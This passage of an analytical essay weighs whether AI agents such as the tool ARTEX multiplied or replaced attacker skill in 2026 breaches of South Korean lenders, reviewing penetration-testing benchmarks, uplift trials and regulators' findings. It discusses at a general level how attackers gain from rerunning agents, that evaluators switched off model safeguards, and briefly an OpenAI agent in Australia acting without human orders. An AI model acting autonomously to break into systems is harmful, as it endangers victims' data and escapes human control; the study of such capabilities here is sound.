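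The claim about creativity is older, and Kaplan has changed his examples of what software cannot do as machines have improved. In 2016 he used an online bank's transfer page, where a scanner would fill in the boxes without knowing what they were for, while a person would try to move money out of somebody else's account. A current language model can read the labels on those boxes. In August 2025 his example was combining several minor flaws into one serious attack. By the TechFinitive interview he said AI could handle "chained reasoning", though he still left the more creative chains, and flaws in a system's business logic, to people.

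*Why AI Alone Won’t Fix the Security Problem* (Kaplan, 2026), published in April, gives the fullest version of this argument. Kaplan argues that real breaches tend to combine a small logic flaw in one process, a wrong permission elsewhere, and an unexpected interaction between two systems. Each looks harmless alone, so an automated tool may not flag any of them.

Later that month, however, Nordvedt (2026) wrote in *What GigaOm and Synack Got Right About AI Pentesting*, published on Synack's own website, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself, some of which had survived decades of human review. Finding what everybody else has overlooked is very close to what Kaplan admired in the best NSA operators. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had already described agents that link the stages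 of an attack without help, and reported that the AI company XBOW had topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of flaws.

Kaplan conceded much of this in September. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra system could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and he accepted that this capability now exists. He replied that developers restrict access to such systems and do not run them unsupervised. But companies also restrict things because they are dangerous, so the restrictions are little evidence for his premise that the system lacks judgement, which is probably his weakest.

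### Where the shortage of defenders comes from

Nothing published about the seven lenders shows that they were short of skilled people. CrowdStrike's findings concern the attacker's tools, files and possible identity, and the Reuters account in The Business Times does not discuss the lenders' security staff. The Korean case would support Kaplan's claim if, for example, a scanner had flagged Shinhan's loan-broker portal and nobody at the bank had understood why it mattered. It would count against his claim if the bank had never tested the portal, or if managers had ignored its experts' warnings, but none of these scenarios has been reported.

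The closest match to Kaplan's description is Daishin Securities, which was not one of the seven lenders. It needed ten days and outside help to work through more than 60,000 signals and confirm a breach. The sorting was laborious, but it took place after the intrusion, and Daishin may have needed more working hours or better software as much as people with rarer judgement.

Kaplan draws the shortage from outside the case, calling it "a talent gap that has persisted for years". He had already described a huge shortage to the Stanford students in 2016. It could matter more now than it did then, but that claim needs separate evidence.

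His company's products make the claim harder to assess. According to the commentary, people who can pick the real attack path out of a thousand machine findings are scarce. But when Kaplan launched Sara in August 2025, he called sifting through false positives "a task at which AI excels" and said that security teams were overwhelmed through no "failure of talent or effort". A Synack press release from March 2026 describes a large company that gave Sara 200 possible vulnerabilities and learned that only two were exploitable. If an AI agent can do this reliably, much of the sorting does not need a scarce expert.

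The two can be reconciled. Confirming that a particular flaw works is different from seeing how three harmless-looking flaws could combine, and Kaplan told TechFinitive that the second task needs people. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the premise to a shortage of people who can invent an attack. The claim about scarcity then depends on the doubtful claim about creativity.

Kaplan does have evidence that machines produce a lot of rubbish. In *Nobody’s in the Cockpit* (Kaplan, 2026), he reported that 95 per cent of the vulnerability reports sent to cURL, a widely used open-source tool, were invalid, and that big reporting platforms put the share at 60 to 80 per cent. But Kara Sprague, who runs HackerOne, says in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that reports to HackerOne rose 76 per cent in a year while the valid share held steady.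 If so, valid and invalid reports each grew by about 76 per cent, and defenders have more sorting to do but also many more genuine problems to fix.

Repairing flaws may be a tighter constraint on defenders than recognising them. In his September article, Kaplan notes that Anthropic and its partners had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the affected software, who had patched 75. He presents this as a case of flaws being found faster than people can judge them. But outside security firms had been helping to check such findings before anyone reported them, and the maintainers asked for a slower pace because they needed time to design repairs. The security veterans interviewed in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) also warned that AI finds bugs faster than anyone can fix them. More people who can recognise an attack path would not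 do much to speed up repairs.

### Ten hard problems or twenty

Kaplan bases his practical advice on an example in which AI takes over the routine work of a firm's best specialist, who can then handle twenty hard problems instead of ten. He says the firm has not eliminated a role but gets twice as much hard work from the person it would find hardest to replace.

The arithmetic works if routine tasks took up half of the specialist's time. In a forty-hour week, the specialist would spend twenty hours on routine tasks and twenty on ten hard problems, at two hours each. Without the routine tasks, there would be time for twenty problems. Kaplan has said elsewhere that the work Sara automates takes up to 80 per cent of a tester's time. At 80 per cent, the same specialist could go from ten problems to fifty. But somebody has to check what the AI produces. If checking takes ten of the twenty hours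 saved in the first example, the specialist gets to fifteen problems.

Whether a job disappears depends on how many hard problems there are. A firm with two specialists and twenty problems now needs only one specialist, but a firm with a hundred problems, most of which nobody has looked at, should keep both. Security is probably closer to the second situation. Research by Synack and the analyst firm Omdia, discussed in the TechFinitive interview, found that organisations test, on average, only 32 per cent of their systems exposed to attack. This is the seller's own research, but few people in the field would be surprised by it. Kaplan also says that his lesson "matters well beyond security", which is a much bigger claim, because plenty of businesses do not have a large backlog of hard problems for their best employee.

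Sidhu and Desai (2026), leaders of Accenture's security business, share Kaplan's doubts about relying on headcount in *Why hiring more people won't solve the cybersecurity talent gap*, published in Fortune in June. But Kaplan's example leaves out the people who used to do the routine work. In many firms they are junior analysts, who learn by doing it. Saurabh (2026), in *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years*, warns that automating alert triage and report drafting is shrinking the pool from which firms will later hire experienced staff. A firm that follows Kaplan's advice and keeps all its experts could still have nobody to replace them in a few years.

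## Two other explanations: AI replaced skill, or weak security let the attacker in

Kaplan attributes the South Korean break-ins to a person who used AI to extend their reach. Others put more weight on the AI itself or on the banks' weak security, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike emphasized both in one interview. In an article published on 22 October, Moon asked him what AI had enabled the attacker to do, and Meyers answered "All of it." He also said that the attack worked because the victims had maintained their systems poorly.

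Both explanations can be true, but they imply different risks. If AI supplied the skill, people who could never have broken into a bank now can, and the number of attackers should rise steeply. If the attack succeeded mainly because the lenders neglected security, a bank that keeps up with routine security work has much less to fear, whoever attacks it.

### Attackers without special skills

President Lee Jae Myung made the bluntest case that AI replaced skill when he told his cabinet that AI lets people hack with ease even without special skills, as reported in The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026). He said this before CrowdStrike had published anything about the attacker's files, so he was judging the technology in general, and his remark is not evidence of how skilled this attacker was.

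The idea behind the remark is still plausible. Mint notes that a sophisticated attack has traditionally needed people with different skills to find weaknesses, write malicious code, compose deceptive messages and make sense of the stolen data. Someone who was good at only one of these had to find partners or give up. An agent tool that is adequate at all of them removes that obstacle, so AI could replace a team well before it could replace the team's best member.

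This prediction differs from Kaplan's. Suppose a country has 100 people who can break into a bank and 10,000 who would like to but don't know how. If AI makes each expert five times as productive, banks face the equivalent of 500 experts, but the police are still looking for 100 people, many of whom they may already know. If AI instead enables one in ten of the others to break in, there are 1,100 attackers, most of whom have no record and no criminal contacts. Banks should worry most about their best-defended systems if Kaplan is right, because better attackers will get further in, but about every minor website they own if the president is right.

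Events since then fit the president's prediction reasonably well, but they don't rule out Kaplan's. ARTEX was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The intelligence firm Infrawatch has found tools of this kind running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines presumably belong to legitimate testers, and one person can run several. More importantly, victims can't tell from a rise in attacks whether new people have started attacking or the old ones attack more often. That would require knowing who the attackers are, and in South Korea nobody has publicly confirmed the identity of even one.

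Skill may also matter more for some attacks than for others. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a surge in newly discovered flaws and attributed the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". That sounds like Kaplan's view, but Whitehouse was talking about flaws that had stayed hidden, which are harder to find than a portal that somebody forgot to protect. AI could multiply the expertise needed to find hidden flaws, but replace the expertise needed to find unprotected portals.

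### What the speed of the attacks proves

Lim Jong-in, the information security professor who thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months, compared the difference in speed to that between a person running and a Ferrari (The Korea Times). The speed is good evidence that software carried out much of the attack, but it doesn't by itself show that the software was AI, because ordinary malicious programs can be extremely fast. The WannaCry worm, which didn't use AI, reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017.

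Lim could reply that WannaCry exploited the same flaw everywhere, whereas banks use different systems and security controls, so a technique that works at one usually needs adapting for the next. Adapting it for several institutions in a few days is much more like the work of an AI agent than of a worm. The traces of ARTEX have since confirmed that the attacker used AI.

The attacker's speed is weaker evidence that AI replaced skill, because an expert using AI would also be fast. To show that AI replaced skill, we would need evidence that the attacker was unskilled as well as fast, and the Korean case provides little evidence of that. The open folders suggest carelessness, but experts can be careless too, and CrowdStrike's suspect may already have had criminal experience.

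Lim also told The Korea Times on 5 October that the agents could choose partner companies' servers over the banks' main systems. If they did so in this case, that would be strong evidence against Kaplan's claim that people pick the targets. But the agents may have simply tried every system they could reach and got into the weak ones, which would not require choosing targets.

Meyers's "All of it" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that AI took part in every stage of the attack, or that the attacker could have done none of it without AI. Only the second reading supports the president, but the first fits better with CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker also used traditional methods.

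### The check of 555 firms

The best-known evidence for neglect comes from a Financial Services Commission (FSC) review of 555 financial firms. By 8 October, the FSC had found deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23.4 per cent, Park reported. Common deficiencies were missing security updates, poor management of systems that their manufacturers no longer support, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Some firms also had outward-facing systems that did not properly check who was connecting or what that user was allowed to see. Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still fell short on the basics after repeated warnings.

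The 23.4 per cent figure is uncertain because the firms assessed themselves against a list of 12 urgent items, as 김 explains in *금융당국 "16곳 해킹·정보 10만건 유출…130곳 보안관리 미흡*. Some of the 425 firms that reported adequate security may have overrated it, which would make the figure an underestimate. But most of the other 130 firms needed to improve on only one or two items, so the result doesn't show severe failings across the sector.

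It also leaves out the most important comparison, which is whether the firms that were breached reported deficiencies more often than the rest. By 14 October the FSC knew of 16 firms with intrusions. If those firms were no worse than the others, about four of them (23.4 per cent of 16) should have reported deficiencies. Neglect would look decisive if twelve did, whereas a count of four would mean the checklist had missed whatever let the intruder in. The published accounts don't give the actual number, though the regulators must be able to work it out.

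Comparing sectors offers a rough substitute. Deficiencies were most common among electronic finance firms and online lending platforms, two of the sectors where intrusions later multiplied. That roughly fits the idea that attackers were finding the worst-maintained systems. But three of the country's five largest banks were among the first victims despite their large security budgets, and it is hard to blame neglect there without identifying what the banks failed to do.

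Most likely, the money went to other systems. According to the news agency Newspim, many of the systems the intruder entered had reportedly been outside the banks' regular security checks. The rules require a check at least once a year but have largely let each firm decide which systems to include, so a bank can pass every year without anyone having examined its portal for loan brokers. An FSC official said the trouble had come from side systems, not the main ones, which the banks guarded well.

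So the rules are partly responsible for the neglect. The FSC now plans to make large firms include every outward-facing system and to check them twice a year. It has also ordered a wider review of about 580 firms. According to SBS, the deadline was 30 November for systems on a firm's own register and is the end of the year for systems not on it. The second deadline suggests regulators expect to find systems firms have lost track of.

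### The British statement of 24 November

The NCSC has seen many attacks of the same kind, which makes South Korea's experience easier to interpret. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), an NCSC post of 24 November, describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents and identifies ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention.

The agency said these tools are fast and cheap, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. Infosecurity Magazine lists the typical openings as default or leaked passwords, badly configured infrastructure and poorly protected APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. In South Korea too, reports named stolen passwords from earlier leaks as one likely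 way in.

These are mostly configuration mistakes, which installing updates doesn't correct. So although missing updates made the headlines, the gaps the Korean checklist covers in checking who may connect to outward-facing systems are probably closer to what went wrong at the banks.

There are two reasons to be cautious about "nearly everything". First, the agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. It says that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be quieter, so its sample probably contains too many clumsy attacks. Second, organisations won't necessarily prevent the break-ins that they could. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, who has more than 20 years in the field, says it is frustrating to still be talking about default passwords. If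 organisations still use them after two decades of advice, an attacker can count on finding some.

Tests of newer models suggest that good security practice may not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

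As far as anyone knows, the Korean attacker had nothing like this, since ARTEX ran mainly on a smaller DeepSeek model. Good security practice is probably enough against the attacks of autumn 2026. It is much less certain to be enough once models like Astra are cheap and open, although Haigh recommends the same familiar measures for that future, carried out faster.

### Old weaknesses and closed core networks

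The obvious objection to blaming neglect is that Korean banks had neglected their side systems long before September 2026. If weak systems had been enough, these attacks should have happened years ago. Something else must have changed, and cheap AI agents are by far the best candidate.

Those who blame neglect can point to larger breaches before the autumn campaign. One at the online retailer Coupang in 2025 affected 33 million people, and one at the streaming service Tving in June 2026 affected nearly 40 million, compared with about 70,000 at the seven lenders. Yun In-su, a KAIST professor who has won the world's best-known hacking competition twice, said that the Coupang case involved an insider, and an insider doesn't need an AI agent. Coupang and Tving show that poor security could lead to very large breaches before anyone had heard of ARTEX, but they don't explain how one campaign reached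 so many financial firms within days, which was new.

Yun's own explanation is economic. Ten months before the bank hacks, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cybersecurity in 'turbulent transition period' as AI changes game, KAIST professor says* (2025), he said that no defence holds forever against repeated attacks, so what matters is cost and efficiency. A small savings bank's website might contain a flaw that an expert could find in two weeks. If the data behind it sells for less than two weeks of the expert's time, nobody looks, and the bank can neglect the site without consequence. Once an agent can do the search for a few dollars, the same flaw is worth looking for. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, made nearly the same point on 3 November. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), he attributes the danger to vulnerabilities "tolerated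 for far too long" that attackers can now find and exploit at scale.

The objection to the president's view is that the attacker did not break into the core banking networks. If AI now gives anybody the skill to hack a bank, it is strange that the attacker took loan-broker records and not the accounts. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told The Korea Times that the intruders came in through a window instead of the front door, which limited what they could steal.

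This objection is good but not conclusive, because no published account shows that the attacker tried to enter the core networks and failed. An attacker who wants data to sell may stop after getting some, and Hwang himself thought the breaches might have been a trial run for something larger. Still, attackers who avoid the main entrance to a system and look for weaker ones usually do so because the main entrance is well defended. The strong defences probably worked, at least against this attacker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made the quality of a bank's security irrelevant.

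### Why neither cause has a share

There is no correct way to divide the attack's success between AI and neglected security, whether by crediting one alone or by a split such as 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent neglect. A simple case shows why.

Imagine a town with 1,000 houses, 20 of which have an unlocked back door. A burglar on foot can try 50 doors in a night and finds one unlocked on average. The burglar then buys a machine that tries all 1,000 doors in one night, and breaks into all 20 unlocked houses.

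The burglaries can't be divided between the machine and the unlocked doors, because their number is the number of doors tried multiplied by the share left open. A field's area can't be divided between its length and its width for the same reason. Without the machine there would have been one burglary instead of 20, so the machine seems to account for 19. If everybody had locked up there would have been none, so the unlocked doors seem to account for all 20. Together that makes 39 burglaries, when only 20 took place.

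Narrower questions do have answers. AI explains why the attacks happened this year and not last year, since security was presumably about as weak in both. Differences in security explain why one firm was breached when another facing the same AI was not. Woori and NH NongHyup saw attempts in the same weeks as Shinhan but found no leak. Luck may have played a part, but the most likely difference is in what the banks had left exposed. The president was explaining the timing of the attacks and Shin Jin-chang was explaining which firms were breached, so they could both be right.

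Because the two factors multiply, halving either one halves the number of break-ins, so each party may as well work on the factor it controls. A bank can't decide which requests DeepSeek will refuse, but it can take a forgotten portal off the internet.

None of this settles the dispute between the president and Kaplan over who is operating the machine, because the town has 20 burglaries whether the buyer was an experienced burglar or a teenager who had never burgled before.

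### Who is responsible

Lee Kwang-hyung writes that people used AI to commit the crimes, and that it did not attack the banks independently. He places responsibility on those who directed and carried out the crimes, but adds that AI developers and financial institutions must still answer questions about their precautions.

This is sensible, because blaming the bank doesn't make the thief less responsible. A burglar is still guilty if the door was open, and a landlord who promised tenants a lock but never fitted one has still failed them. Lee's rule works less well when nobody gave the order, as was apparently the case with the OpenAI agent in Australia, because there is little to examine except the developer's precautions.

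Lee proposes that developers test for dangerous uses before release, respond quickly to suspicious activity, and require human approval for potentially damaging actions, with a record of who gave it. Human approval would do little against somebody like the Korean attacker, who would have been the one approving the actions and could have removed the approval step from an open-source tool. Lee accepts that nobody can easily recall software once it has spread, and he opposes blanket bans because legitimate researchers need the same tools. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the companies that run the models and on the banks.

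Lim disagrees with the regulators about how hard to press the banks. He told The Korea Times on 29 October that hacked companies "are victims, too", and that bigger fines won't help firms that cannot fend off such attacks alone. He wants the president's office to lead a joint defence instead. The FSC has said it will be flexible about weaknesses that firms find and fix during the current review, but strict about breaches that come afterwards. A bill still pending in parliament in early October would allow fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's total revenue for serious leaks and make the chief executive ultimately responsible for security.

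Their disagreement is partly about facts. A fine changes behaviour only if the firm could have prevented the breach. If the NCSC is right that good practice stops nearly everything, the threat of a fine gives managers a reason to do work they have been putting off. But a fine only adds to the victim's losses if, as Lim says, "humans simply cannot keep up". The British evidence is better for the attacks seen so far, because it rests on many incidents, while Lim offers a general judgement. But Lim is right that firms differ widely in budget and ability, and a small online lender may know what it ought to do and have nobody to do it. Lim doesn't mention that the FSC's leniency during the review also encourages honest reporting. Firms that reported on themselves in October had every reason to tick "adequate", and they have less reason to do so if they can admit a fault without being penalised.

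## How much AI adds to a single attacker

Kaplan and the South Korean president disagree largely about what researchers call uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a change in what people can do that results from their access to AI. Measuring it requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. The ideal comparison for the Korean case would be the same attacker trying the same seven lenders without agents. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from other experiments and other attacks.

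Most of the experiments measure how much an AI system can do alone rather than uplift. That is easier to measure because it requires no volunteers. The study that Kaplan cites in Fortune is one of these experiments.

### Kaplan's benchmark

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026), Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested six AI systems, each a language model running in an agent tool. The web part of the test used 15 real web applications with 110 weaknesses. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 had been unknown until shortly before, and the researchers planted the other 36. The network part used eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys. A system got credit for a break-in only if an automatic checker confirmed that it had worked.

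The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its agent tool Codex, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks without hints and 33.0 per cent with them. On the company networks, hints raised its success rate from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. Kaplan describes the hints as the kind an experienced operator supplies. If he were right, the doubling on the web tasks would directly measure what an expert adds to an AI system.

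But the hints were much more specific than that. Without them, a system received only the website's address. At the first level of hints, the researchers also told it which pages had weaknesses. At the second level, they added the type of weakness on each page. The 33.0 per cent comes from the second level, but the score was already 32.1 per cent at the first, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing which pages to attack.

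Liu and colleagues could supply a list of the weaknesses because they had chosen them themselves. An operator looking at a bank's website for the first time has no such list, however experienced they are. They can give direction, but it may turn out to be wrong. Similarly, an experienced proofreader might advise someone looking for misprints in a book to check the footnotes first, because people get careless there. A list of every page with a misprint would be a large part of the answer, and only someone who already knew where the misprints were could write it.

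Attackers have something similar when a flaw in widely used software becomes public, and Liu and colleagues compare the second level of hints to that situation. This doesn't support Kaplan's argument, because a beginner can read a public warning as well as an expert can.

### Trying again instead of asking an expert

The table shows how many of the 110 weaknesses two of the systems found, calculated from their web scores. "One try" is the average of three tries, and "three tries" counts every weakness found in at least one of the three.

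| What the system knew | GPT-5.5, one try | GPT-5.5, three tries | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one try | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The website's address | 18 | 31 | 9 | 20 |
| Also which pages had weaknesses | 35 | 52 | 16 | 33 |
| Also the type of each weakness | 36 | 48 | 23 | 48 |

Hints raised GPT-5.5's total from 18 weaknesses to 36. Running it three times without hints raised the total to 31, a gain of 13, compared with 18 from hints. Each try took about 28 minutes per application, so an attacker with no knowledge of security and little patience can get most of the benefit that Kaplan attributes to an experienced operator by rerunning the same system.

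Comparing three tries with one is a little unfair. Three tries found 52 weaknesses when GPT-5.5 was told which pages to check, and 48 when it was also told the type of weakness. Extra information shouldn't make the result worse, so differences of about four weaknesses are probably chance. With three tries each, the hints still raised the number found by more than half. Repetition easily replaces much, but not all, of the benefit of knowing where to look.

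Repetition also has diminishing returns. If each weakness had the same 16.1 per cent chance of being found on every try, three tries would find 110 × (1 − 0.839³), or about 45. They found 31 because they kept finding the same easy weaknesses, and 17 of the 31 were found at least twice. This supports Kaplan's argument from September that a model run a thousand times will keep missing the same things. Those misses matter more to a defender, who wants to find every weakness, than to a thief, who needs only one.

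DeepSeek's scores are relevant because the Korean attacker also relied on a DeepSeek model, though a different version. On its own, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found half as many weaknesses per try as GPT-5.5. With full hints and three tries, it found 48, the same number as GPT-5.5. Good leads can apparently make up for a weaker model, which supports Kaplan's view if experts can provide them.

The results were similar on the company networks. A map of the network barely helped, raising GPT-5.5's score from 31.7 to 32.5 per cent. The score rose to 46.3 per cent when the researchers named known flaws on particular machines, a hint that reveals more of the answer than a list of pages does. With three tries and no hints, the model scored 43.9 per cent.

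A proper test of Kaplan's claim would compare how the system performs when guided by an experienced operator who doesn't know where the weaknesses are, when guided by a beginner, and when left to run for longer. Liu and colleagues didn't set out to do this, and their study has no human participants whose skill could affect the results.

### Where the agents went wrong

Kaplan could have made a better argument by using the same study's account of why the systems failed. On the web tasks, they failed mainly because they stayed too close to an application's starting page and never reached the pages with the weaknesses. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the weaknesses two interactions from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six away.

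On the company networks, the systems wasted much of their effort on machines that had nothing to exploit. Liu and colleagues write that an experienced tester would rank the machines by how exposed they are and what they could lead to, and that current agents often can't. In one case, the systems took control of an internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the information they needed to go further. An agent tool designed for penetration testing failed at the same tasks, so the researchers' use of general programming tools wasn't the only problem.

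This is close to what Kaplan says the best NSA operators could do, and other research supports the same conclusion. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that agents still perform poorly on attacks with many stages. On one benchmark in the survey, which has 346 tasks and divides an attack into stages, the systems did worst at the decision-making stage.

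How much the agents' weak exploration protects a bank depends on what the attacker wants. It does little to protect data behind a page two steps from the front of a website that brokers use. Getting from there into a core banking network would presumably take the kind of long, branching attack at which agents did badly. The Korean lenders lost data from supporting systems, while their core networks were untouched. We would expect that from an attacker who relied heavily on agents like these, but also from a human thief who took the easy data and left.

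Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do. He et al. conclude that tests modelled on hacking contests tend to overstate how well agents do in the real world. On one benchmark they cover, success fell by 29 per cent once the designers removed 71 detected cases of memorised answers. Liu et al., however, stopped each system after a fixed number of steps or two hours, while a criminal can let an agent run all week. GPT-5.5 also found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for generating images, but earned no points for it because the flaw wasn't on the test's list.

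### Finding a weakness and using it

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, five open-source agent tools for penetration testing used up to 90 per cent of the weaknesses when told what they were, but found only about 50 per cent unaided. Agents therefore appear to be poor at finding weaknesses but excellent at using them, which would make an expert who could point them to the right place very valuable.

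Those two figures come from different conditions. The 90 per cent is the best result among agents that also had a library of tested examples of how to exploit such weaknesses, while the 50 per cent is for agents without the library. The fair comparison keeps the library the same for both tasks. On the 50 weaknesses that all five agents faced, the results without it were:

| Agent tool | Found | Used after being told what it was |
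|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 27 | 33 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 29 | 29 |
| RedAmon | 28 | 29 |
| NeuroSploit | 26 | 27 |
| Deceptioon | 24 | 24 |

Only one of the five agents was clearly better at using weaknesses than at finding them. With the library, the agents found 84 to 90 per cent of the weaknesses and used 62 to 90 per cent, so most were then better at finding them. The large gap in the paper's summary comes mainly from the library.

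The test of whether an agent had found a flaw was also unusually strict, because the agent had to identify the particular known flaw, for example by its catalogue number, which a real attacker doesn't need to do. Each target was a separate installation built around one weakness, so the agents had less to search than in the Fudan study, where an application had seven weaknesses on average. The larger search may be why knowing the location made such a difference in the Fudan study.

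The library is expertise that somebody wrote down once, and it improved every agent that had access to it. One agent went from exploiting 33 of the 50 weaknesses to exploiting 45, with no expert guiding it as it worked. A lot of expertise can apparently be stored and copied for beginners to use, whereas Kaplan describes it as something the operator brings to each attack. Some of the gain may reflect how closely the library matched the test, so it would probably be smaller against a bank's own software.

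### Four hundred attacks on one target

An attacker can't tell from a score averaged over many tasks whether a given run will work. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how consistently attacks succeed by having four language models attack the same deliberately insecure machine 100 times each. The machine ran three services, and a run counted as a full success only if the model broke into all three.

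Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managed this in 85 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen in 25. Service outages at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, so it seems to have succeeded every time the service stayed up. Qwen's main problem was declaring the job finished before it had got into everything, which it did in 52 runs.

All four models were old by the autumn of 2026, the target was easy, and the instructions listed the phases of the attack. But repeating an unreliable attack also raises the chance of success with newer models. Qwen succeeded in a quarter of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, and for ten runs it is 94 per cent. A thief who pays a few dollars per run can tolerate a failure rate that would stop a company from hiring a tester. Repetition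 helps only if the agent has some chance of breaking in, which it may not have against a well-built system.

Real defenders can also react, whereas Erdem's machine did not. Ten noisy attempts on a monitored bank give it ten chances to notice and block the intruder. In the Fudan study, the agents repeatedly set off traps and left warnings in the logs. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful against forgotten systems that nobody monitors.

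### Agents and professional testers

The comparison of agents with professionals that Kaplan cited in September is more realistic than these benchmarks because it took place on a university's live network. According to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the best agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall. About 82 per cent of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

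The researchers had built ARTEMIS themselves. Existing agent tools, including Codex, did worse than most of the human participants on the same network. So a good part of the result depended on the quality of the agent tool's design, which takes skill.

An attack with a good agent tool still needs an expert, but the expert can be the person who wrote the tool. The developer of ARTEX presumably knew a great deal about penetration testing, and whoever attacked the Korean lenders could use that knowledge without having it themselves. So AI replaced the attacker's skill from the bank's point of view and multiplied the developer's skill from the developer's, although the developer didn't want it used that way.

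The professionals still had some advantages over the agents, which produced more false reports and had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface, such as clicking through menus. A tester loses credibility with a client over false reports, but a false report only wastes some of a thief's time unless the thief acts on it.

### Trials with beginners

The most direct evidence of how much AI helps attackers comes from a trial described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by the research organisation RAND. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to study people who are less skilled than expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges. Half of the participants had access to AI tools.

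RAND found no statistically significant improvement in beginners' hacking when they used AI. Almost nobody succeeded on the harder challenges, even with AI.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because with about 78 people in each group it could reliably detect only large effects. If 30 per cent of the people without AI solved a challenge, roughly 52 per cent of those with AI would have to solve it for a trial of this size to usually detect the difference. A smaller improvement could still matter a lot to banks, because so many people might try an attack. And when almost everybody fails a challenge, a trial can't distinguish a useless tool from one that gets people most of the way to a solution.

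RAND revised its view within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes hacking available to far more people than the models of 2025 did, including people without special expertise. The new study is consistent with the trial, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice still has to understand the answer, carry it out and work out what went wrong. An agent does those things itself, so a beginner's lack of skill is much less of an obstacle.

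Comparing agents with people is still weaker evidence than a second randomised trial would be. A beginner might give an agent a poor goal, stop it too early or believe a false report, and a study of what agents can do won't measure all of these mistakes. In one demonstration reported by HeadTopics, researchers gave ARTEX a short instruction that a person with no security knowledge could have written. ARTEX got into a web server and ran a program there with no further help. That is a good reason to take the RAND conclusion seriously, though one demonstration is little evidence of how often the same thing would fail.

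Kaplan's best evidence that AI helps experts more is a three-day contest of 36 challenges, in which Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

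This is the pattern we would expect if AI multiplies skill. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and beginners who bring agents to a contest may differ from those who don't. Among weaker teams, the least confident may have been the keenest on AI. Hack The Box also has something to sell, and it presents the results to security managers in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. That document describes the AI teams as having people in the loop, so the contest measured how well people worked with agents, a skill beginners may lack, rather than what happens when a beginner hands over the job.

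My reading of these results would be too neat if they all came from the same generation of AI, but they don't.

The contest results came out in March 2026 and the RAND trial ended in January, so both involved older models than the April agents. Beginners may have needed skill to get anything out of AI in 2025, but much less skill by the following autumn.

### Newer models

The best system in the Fudan study used a model from April 2026, five months before the Korean attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* indicates how much models can improve in that time. The AI Security Institute measures how long a hacking task a model can complete alone with 80 per cent reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas the previous November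 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

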